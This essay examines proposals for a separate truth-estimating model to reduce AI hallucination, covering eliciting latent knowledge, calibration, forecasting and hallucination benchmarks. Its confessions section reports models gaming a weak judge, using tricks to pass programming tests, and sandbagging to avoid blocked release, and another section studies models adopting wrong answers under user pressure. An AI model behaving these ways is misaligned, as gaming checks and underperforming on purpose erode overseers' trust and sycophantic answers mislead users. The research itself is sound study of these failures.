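Stomach ulcers show the difference between truth and informed opinion. Most doctors blamed stress and stomach acid until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium causes many ulcers. Suppose someone had trained a Predictor on everything written up to 1980. Textbooks, lectures and medical advice would have supported the older view. A variable that tracked informed opinion would have explained those texts very well but given the wrong answer about bacteria.

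Paul Christiano and colleagues described a related problem in 2021, which they called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The aim is to get a model to report what it has learned about the world, even where nobody can check the report. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that developers normally give a variable its meaning by training the model on examples of it. They have no examples for causes that nobody has observed. A model trained only on questions that people can answer correctly could learn to report either the truth or what people would conclude. Both would give the correct answer to every training question, and their answers would differ only on questions that people get wrong.

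Bengio and colleagues reply with an argument they call semantic anchoring. The Predictor uses the same words for a claim that somebody made and for the variable that represents whether the claim is true. That variable has to fit paraphrases and translations of the claim, statements that follow from it or contradict it, and any relevant measurements. A variable with a different, hidden meaning might explain some of these records, but Bengio and colleagues expect it to fail on others. The prior also favors short theories, so a hidden meaning that made a theory longer would have to explain the records better to make up for the added length.

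They add that facts constrain one another in a way that claims don't. Two people can make contradictory claims, but the claims can't both be true, so raising the probability that one is true has to lower the probability that the other is.

This reply is strongest where people have measured something. If a bacterium causes ulcers, that helps explain why it turns up in tissue samples and why patients recover after taking antibiotics, while what informed people believed in 1980 explains neither. But where the records consist almost entirely of what people wrote, opinion may explain them as well as truth does, or better. A theory in which the experts are wrong also has to explain why they are wrong, which makes it longer.

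Consistency doesn't separate truth from expert consensus very well either. A settled expert opinion is much the same in French as in English, and experts try not to contradict themselves. A rule against contradictions keeps a model from agreeing with everyone at once, but not from agreeing with the consensus.

Collecting more text might not help. The accuracy argument requires data that become increasingly informative about how the world works. If every record would look the same under both meanings, no amount of data could distinguish them.

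Bengio and colleagues treat semantic anchoring as a premise that still needs testing. They suggest checking that the Predictor's answers are consistent and inspecting the explanations that the Explainer proposes. These tests could catch a Predictor that treats one person's statements as truth, but a Predictor that had learned what informed people believe, instead of what is true, could pass nearly all of them.

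In the talk, Bengio said this part of the plan could prove hard. He has arguments that the variables' meanings shouldn't drift, but said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Passing this test would show that the Predictor understands the words, but an ordinary language model is a poor guide to whether experts are right.

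He also offers a weaker guarantee than a full solution to ELK. He argues that people could eventually trust the Predictor's confident verdicts on statements that follow from the data, though it might answer "unknown" about things it could have deduced. For uncertain matters, such as whether an action will cause harm, he would ask whether the posterior probability lies in some range, such as 90% to 95%, because that question has a definite answer. But if the stress theory of ulcers had a posterior of 92% given the records from 1980, a perfect Predictor would correctly confirm that the figure was between 90% and 95%, even though the theory was later overturned.

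The 2026 paper likewise says that the design only partly solves ELK, since a network could contain beliefs that it can't express in words. The paper's safety argument doesn't depend on a full solution, but an incomplete one matters more for its accuracy argument, which requires "X is true" to mean that X is true.

### Common misconceptions

An obvious test is to ask about things that many people get wrong. TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 such questions. The largest models at the time were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models were better at imitating people.

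A high score today would be harder to interpret. The questions have been public for years, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training. The answers also come from reference works and other respected sources, so a model could get full marks by learning what informed people would say, for example that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon with the naked eye. Tests of common misconceptions can show that a model has stopped repeating popular errors, but not that it could correct the experts.

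To test that, researchers could train a model only on records from before experts changed their minds, then ask about the disputed claim. The model shouldn't have to be certain that bacteria cause ulcers, because the evidence in 1980 may not have justified certainty. But over many such cases, it should rate the claims that experts later accepted as more probable than experts did at the time. The researchers would also need cases where the experts turned out to be right. Otherwise a model could do well by always disagreeing with them.

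### Forecasting, where the answers come later

Forecasting has a similar advantage, because nobody can know the answer when the model makes its prediction, and the outcome later settles the question regardless of what informed people expected. A system that only reported what the best human forecasters would say could match them but not consistently beat them.

The best AI systems have now roughly caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. ForecastBench compares the two groups on questions from prediction markets and questions that software generates from databases. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it uses a version of the Brier score adjusted for difficulty, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

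In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. These questions often require judgment about one-off events, so the frequency of past events is less helpful.

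The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since its business is human superforecasting, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

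A contest with current human forecasters gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03. Professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so adding more forecasters didn't make up for including weaker ones.

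Forecasting results support behavioral fixes. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Its probabilities are about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and it doesn't use a new kind of truth estimator. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

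The forecasting results don't show that a model can learn truth without an answer key, because the outcomes eventually provide one. Developers can check past forecasts against those outcomes and adjust their systems. A claim about why a Roman emperor changed a policy may never have an outcome to check it against.

Once somebody has trained a Predictor, it could enter the same contests, but its developers couldn't use the results to choose between versions. They could only record the outcomes as ordinary data for a later training run. Competitors could choose whichever of their own versions had forecast best, which might give them an advantage.

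### Questions about causes

Some questions about the future never get a full answer. Among the remaining challenges, Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The Democrats will either win or lose, so nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

Outside critics of the Scientist AI raise a related objection to its accuracy. They argue that a fixed set of records shows which things occur together but isn't enough to work out what causes what. If people who take a certain drug have lower blood pressure, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. A scientist could run an experiment to find out, but the Predictor is trained only on the records it has.

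The objection is correct about records with no further assumptions, but Bengio and colleagues add an assumption by excluding theories in which an effect comes before its cause. The data would also include other people's experiments, so a randomized trial of the drug could settle the question without the Predictor running one. Some ambiguities would remain. In the paper's example, the data can't show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way around, but this ambiguity is harmless because both theories make the same predictions.

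For a drug that nobody has tested in a trial, the two explanations predict different results if doctors start prescribing it more widely. The Predictor should keep both explanations and report a probability between their predictions. Its answer would still depend partly on each explanation's prior probability, and more records of the same kind might never change that.

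## Whether the estimate has to come from a separate model

A second model is unnecessary if the assistant's own estimate of truth is good enough. But developers also train the assistant to give answers that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this favors outputs for their effect on the reader. This could also affect the probabilities the assistant states, since they are outputs too. A separate truth estimator would avoid that pressure, but it would mean paying for another model.

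### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known sign of damage comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Post-training made its probabilities less accurate, raising its calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions from 0.007 to 0.074. But post-training also greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

Later models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models with their pretrained versions on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average calibration error was about 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.22 for the post-trained models given questions in chat format. Post-training itself accounted for most of the increase, and the chat format added about 0.03. The increase was smallest for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and largest for Gemma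 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421. In all three model families, the error rose more for the smaller model.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains this as a result of pretraining. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability would improve the model's predictions of text, so pretraining should remove the gap, provided the model can tell how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Rewarding good answers doesn't create this pressure, and many of the post-trained models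 were overconfident.

Pleasing users can't be the whole cause, though. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason step by step on math, these models also became miscalibrated, without any post-training. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up a modest share of the 50 answers.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. In one family of Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that training on preferred answers did much more damage than training on example conversations. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that training on example instructions did the damage and that reinforcement learning from human feedback added little. If the second result holds generally, training a model to imitate good answers is enough to harm its calibration,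 even without rewarding it for pleasing people.

Much of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues took a model trained on human feedback, divided the logarithms of its probabilities by 2.5, and converted the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two options, this turns 95% into about 76%. This adjustment largely fixed calibration on several tests, although they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions it couldn't fix. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a model's pretrained version to recalibrate the post-trained one. The developer already has the pretrained version, so using it this way doesn't require another training run.

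### When a user objects

Rescaling can't help if pressure from a user changes the answer itself. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then pushed a particular wrong answer for up to four turns, first by contradicting the model, then by asserting the wrong answer confidently, insisting on it and appealing to authority. Once the model had adopted the wrong answer, the researchers asked the question again in the same conversation and in a new one.

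| | Adopted the wrong answer | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

The first column is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. When the pressure was worded in twelve other ways, each in a single message, the three models tested adopted the wrong answer less often, by 13 to 29 percentage points on average. The two follow-up questions were also worded differently, but Llama's result held up in a fairer comparison. It answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole argument still in the conversation, and 42 when only the question and a neutral acknowledgment came before the follow-up. Most of the other models recovered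 more easily than Llama. Six hosted models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, together adopted 87 wrong answers, and gave the right answer in 79 of those cases when asked again in the same conversation.

A new conversation helps only if the model had already learned the answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice in a row. Starting a new conversation corrected none of the answers. Offering the option to abstain led the model to decline 94% of these questions, but also 62% of the ones it had been answering correctly.

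Tran measured P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer. When a user talked Qwen out of a right answer and into a wrong one, P(True) was on average 0.85 lower for the new answer than for the original. When the user offered the right answer with the same phrases, P(True) barely changed on average. So Qwen apparently still rated the wrong answer as false while repeating it to the user, and software could have used P(True) to show a warning. The confidence Qwen stated in words was less useful, because it fell as the conversation went on even when accuracy was steady or rising. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that pressure from a user can corrupt what a model says while leaving P(True) largely intact.

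A drop in confidence after an objection is sometimes justified. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and users object to 5% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. An objection should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.05/0.5, which lowers the odds from 9 to 0.9 and the probability from 90% to about 47%. If the same user objects three more times without adding a reason, the probability should hardly change again.

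The models that Dutta and colleagues tested were poor at this kind of weighing. The test used 115 questions on which one of three small models had already adopted a wrong answer. After a user made an unsupported claim, the models answered correctly 110 times when the claim was true and 7 times when it was false. Even when the false claim came with accurate evidence against it, they answered correctly only 33 times.

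Checking the answer outside the conversation doesn't solve this. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that, whenever a model changed its answer, put the question to it twice more in separate new conversations and abstained if the two answers differed. Cases where a wrong answer persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of genuine corrections, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations left out the correction. A separate truth estimator given only the claim would have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor could take the conversation as input and treat the objection as a communication act, but it would have to learn how often people who object are right.

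### A second output with its own reward

Bengio objects to the reward more than to the shared weights. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described a later version of the Scientist AI in which one network would both choose actions and estimate the harm they might cause. He thinks this could be safe because the developers would control the training of both parts and would use no reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues made the same small model overconfident or well calibrated by changing only the reward, which also suggests that the reward matters a great deal.

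OpenAI has tried to reward honesty separately from answer quality inside an ordinary language model. In its work on confessions, which began to appear in late 2025, a model answers a request and then writes a report on its answer. The report covers what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it, and any uncertainties. A second model grades the report only for honesty, and that grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

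In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favor honest reports. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will then favor the trick. If a false report would also fool the judge half the time, an honest report earns more reward as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time. That should be easy, because the honest report points to the exact fault.

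They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse during training at spotting such failures in the answers. The confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100% over the same period, although the same weak judge graded them.

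Barak and colleagues then compared confessions from before and after training, using kinds of misbehavior that the training hadn't covered. When a model had misbehaved, it had often reported being unsure before training, and training made it more likely to report a specific failure. When it hadn't misbehaved, its reports were mostly accurate even without the training. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, but most of those cases were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it had done so because a high score would have blocked its release.

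The most important failure for hallucination is that models confessed less reliably when their errors came from genuine confusion. A model that invents a citation may have internal signs that it is guessing, and could learn to report them, but a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it strongly associates him with the city has no such signs to report. The judge also works without reference answers, so OpenAI can use the method in many kinds of training, but if the model and the judge share a false belief, the judge could give the model the highest score for honesty when it states that belief.

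Sharing weights may even help because, unlike a separate estimator, a model writing a confession has access to the activations that produced the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's.

### What a second model would cost

In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that adding an equally capable Predictor to an existing assistant would take about twice as much computing power, and Bengio called this "roughly right". The doubling comes from training two models. Bengio doesn't expect a Predictor to cost much more than a language model of the same size, because it could use the same raw text, network designs and training techniques.

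He expects a model that only predicts harm to need less computing power. The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to a model's size and the amount of text, so a model a tenth as large, trained on the same text, would add about 10%. But a small model is poorly suited to checking general knowledge, because it is least likely to have learned the obscure facts that an assistant gets wrong. A small model could make more sense in a narrow field such as drug doses.

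A second model also costs money to run. A biography with 30 factual claims would need 30 queries, and more if the Explainer proposed several sets of statements for each claim. A confession or a stated confidence needs only some extra text from a model that is already running.

Training the Predictor from scratch costs more than fine-tuning an existing model, but the safety guarantee depends on starting from a network with no abilities. Bengio plans to test both on a small scale. In one experiment, he would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, he would fine-tune a larger model and track whether deception falls as training continues.

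LawZero has run into a practical problem with the second experiment. Most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. That makes it hard to tell whether the new objective reduces a model's real ability. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio thought a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a full-scale model would cost billions.

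### Whether a second model would make the same mistakes

A second model is worth little as a check if it is wrong about the same things. Suppose an assistant and a separate estimator each misjudge 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, the estimator will miss one in ten of the assistant's errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models from different companies. At that level, both models would be wrong about 6% of claims:

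0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

The estimator would then miss six in ten of the assistant's errors, even though it was as accurate as before.

Those three models all had ordinary training. The Predictor would be trained differently, so its errors might overlap less, but nobody can measure the overlap until someone trains one. The likely overlap also depends on the kind of error. An estimator not rewarded for pleasing users would be less likely to repeat a mistake that came from flattery. If a fact is missing from the training data, the estimator will lack it too, but it can still give the assistant's guess a low probability. Developers can get much of that benefit for less money by asking the assistant the same question several times.

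A second model would help most where the assistant is wrong every time, such as on a falsehood that many people repeat. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that current models would start to repeat a false claim if their training text contained it often enough. Wiblin pointed out that they already reject the flat Earth and most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said that current models also pick up prejudices that most people share, which are a harder case. He expects the Predictor to resist these better because its explanations have to fit everything else it has learned. As with stomach ulcers in 1980, that can work only if some of the records conflict with the popular view.

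## How often the best models still hallucinate

Training a second model to estimate truth makes less sense if developers have nearly stopped the first one from hallucinating. They have made large gains. In November 2025, the top-ranked model on a hard test of factual recall answered about 31% of the questions wrong. A year later, the top model answered about 5% wrong on a harder version of the test. But it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and a close rival got 22% wrong.

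### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

The test is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson and colleagues used software to write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and to remove ambiguous or overly easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models answer the questions without search or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

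A grading model then sorts the replies. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering improves a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper.

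The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it can change for several reasons. Each hypothetical model below is asked 100 questions and gives no partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| Learns 30 answers it had got wrong | 70 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 60 |
| Declines 20 questions it had got wrong | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20 |
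| Learns the 20 answers it had declined to give | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The second and third models have the same hallucination rate, but one answers far more questions correctly than the other. The fourth model's rate rises to 100%, although it gives no more wrong answers than before. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a very low rate. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

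### The leaders, and a reported 4.2%

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the test on 27 October. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers, and similar algebra gives the missing figures for Carbon. The shares in the table are therefore approximate, and Carbon's don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

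| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partially right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. A larger penalty for errors would increase Carbon's lead.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower rate for Carbon, 4.2%, dated 7 November. But on the leaderboard at the start of that month, Carbon's rate was 11% at its high reasoning setting, while a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4%. Voss doesn't name a reasoning setting, so the 4.2% could come from another setting of Carbon, or it could be Argon's rate misattributed to Carbon.

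Voss also writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time", which misreads the measure. A model that answered 59% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 4.2% would give wrong answers to only 1.7% of all questions.

Argon's 4% is the lowest rate on the leaderboard, but its net score wasn't in the top three. It therefore can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partially answered at least about half.

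### A year of falling rates

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the time GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, the best score Artificial Analysis listed on the same version of the test was 33. Carbon scored 54, but on the harder version.

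Google's models show how much a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, which makes it about 50%. But the newer model was no more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro, with 56%, still ranked third for accuracy on the later leaderboard, behind two settings of GPT-5.5. If both Google models got 56% right, wrong answers fell from about 39 per hundred questions to 22 because the newer model declined to answer more often.

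The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose from 81% for GPT-5 in November 2025 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which also answered four percentage points more of the questions correctly.

The rise to 92% may not have meant more wrong answers. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, so at its hallucination rate it got about 49% wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol got 57% right, as GPT-5.5 did, it would have got only about 40% wrong. Its hallucination rate would still have been higher because it rarely declined to answer the questions it didn't get right.

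On the same assumption, Astra would have got 61% right and about 20% wrong. Roughly four points of that improvement would come from knowing more, and the other 16 from declining or giving partial answers.

The results show little sign that developers lowered their models' rates by training on the test questions. Models trained on the public questions should do noticeably better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets in version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

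These rates are still a poor guide to ordinary use. The questions are deliberately difficult, so errors are more common than in everyday conversation. The questions also have short, exact answers, and the prompt encourages models to decline to answer, whereas a user who asks for a biography or a legal brief does not.

Other tests rank models differently. Vectara's leaderboard checks whether a summary is faithful to its source document. Voss reports July 2026 hallucination rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model. Summarizing requires hardly any recalled knowledge, so a model can do well on this test and badly on AA-Omniscience.

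### Why court cases keep rising

Errors in everyday use are harder to count, because nobody knows how many answers people receive or how many they check. Courts provide one of the few public records. Voss reports that by June 2026 a tracker had listed 1,598 US cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

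These are running totals, so they would rise even if new cases became rarer. But the tracker added about 1,400 new cases in a year, at least seven times as many as in the year before.

The number of cases can rise while models improve, because it also depends on how many people use AI to write filings, how often they fail to check the citations, and how often somebody notices and reports an invented one. If the chance of an invented citation per filing halved over that year and nothing else changed except use, people must have submitted at least fourteen times as many AI-assisted filings to produce the increase. More likely, judges and opposing lawyers also got better at looking for invented citations. The tracker's count can't separate these causes or distinguish a leading model with search from an old free chatbot.

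A low error rate can also leave many long documents with at least one error. If each of 30 citations in a brief has an independent 1% chance of being invented, 26% of briefs will contain at least one invented citation. Halving that chance to 0.5% lowers the share of briefs to 14%.

Another Artificial Analysis benchmark accounts for this. It gives models 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and checks the finished work against the source documents. A model gets no credit for a task if its work contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This test is more useful than a question about coal coke to a lawyer who has to sign the document.

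Voss reports that Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a review priced at about AU$440,000 because it contained invented academic citations and an invented quotation. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in its AI search summaries, treating them as Google's own statements. If other courts rule the same way, a company whose product answers a very large number of questions may still face liability even if its error rate falls.

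### Which fix deserves the credit

Between models, a developer may change the size, the training text, the reasoning and the rewards for declining to answer, and add better search. The overall improvement doesn't show how much each change contributed, though the published scores narrow the range of possibilities.

Models answer AA-Omniscience without search, so search can't explain any of their gains on it. But earlier comparisons of the same models with and without search showed that it matters a great deal in ordinary use.

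More reasoning doesn't seem to raise accuracy much at the top settings. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. On the original version, GPT-5.5 also gained one percentage point between its top two settings. Small gains make sense, since thinking for longer can't supply a fact that the model didn't store in training. These are good comparisons because only the setting changes, but both settings already involve a lot of reasoning, so the results don't show how a model that had never learned to reason would do.

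Size probably helps models store more facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led the original accuracy ranking because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters, but this is a guess based on one model. Jackson and colleagues found better evidence that knowledge and caution don't simply follow from general ability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was better at most other tasks. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests but badly on this one because they guessed so often.

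Most of the change in the Google and OpenAI comparisons above comes from models declining to answer more often. Abstention training aims for this result, but the scores don't show that the training caused it. A model might also decline more because it has become better at judging its own knowledge, or because it follows the prompt's instruction more closely.

Experiments that change only the reward give better evidence about cause. Wei and colleagues' comparison of two and three rewards shows that training a model to abstain can reduce wrong answers by at least as much as they fell between Google's two models. It doesn't show that Google trained its models this way. Voss also cites an October 2026 study by First Page Sage, a marketing agency, in which AI platforms that more often declined to answer hallucinated less. Those platforms differ in many other ways, so the study gives little evidence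 that declining caused the difference.

Developers now have a clearer incentive to train for caution than they did in mid-2025, when Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all the leading benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking of general ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. At those weights, a model at Carbon's level gains from answering one more doubtful question only if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right. Developers also get publicity for improving on this measure. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributed the model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

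### What a truth estimator would have to beat

Bengio and colleagues have not reported a trained Predictor, so there is no score to compare with these. A truth estimator also couldn't take AA-Omniscience on its own, because it estimates whether statements are true and the test requires answers to questions. But it could rate another model's answers, and software could withhold those rated more likely false than true.

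Suppose an estimator checked Claude Fable 5.1's answers, of which 68 per hundred questions are right and 22 are wrong. A perfect one would raise the net score from 46 to 68. To beat Carbon's 54, an estimator that wrongly withheld 5% of the right answers would have to catch more than about 52% of the wrong ones:

68 × 0.95 − 22 × (1 − 0.52) ≈ 54

That seems achievable, but a method that takes less work might achieve it too. The fair comparison would be with asking Fable the same question several times, or with training it to decline as readily as Carbon does.

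An estimator would have far fewer errors to catch in Carbon's answers, and catching all of them would add only about five points. It could help more by identifying correct answers to the questions Carbon declines, if Carbon produces any when made to answer.

Artificial Analysis's Decision Index tests something closer to what a truth estimator does. It includes an adapted version of AA-Omniscience and also checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone rewords the options or negates the question. A truth estimator should do well on that check, since the probabilities it gives to a claim and its negation ought to add up to 100%.

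None of these benchmarks covers the cases where Bengio and colleagues expect the largest advantage. Like TruthfulQA, AA-Omniscience takes its answers from authoritative sources, so it can't show whether a model could correct those sources. The biology hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues used are a better match, because the model has to weigh evidence and give a probability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol got Brier scores there no better than a constant 50% would get, so any method that beats a constant 50% would also beat them.
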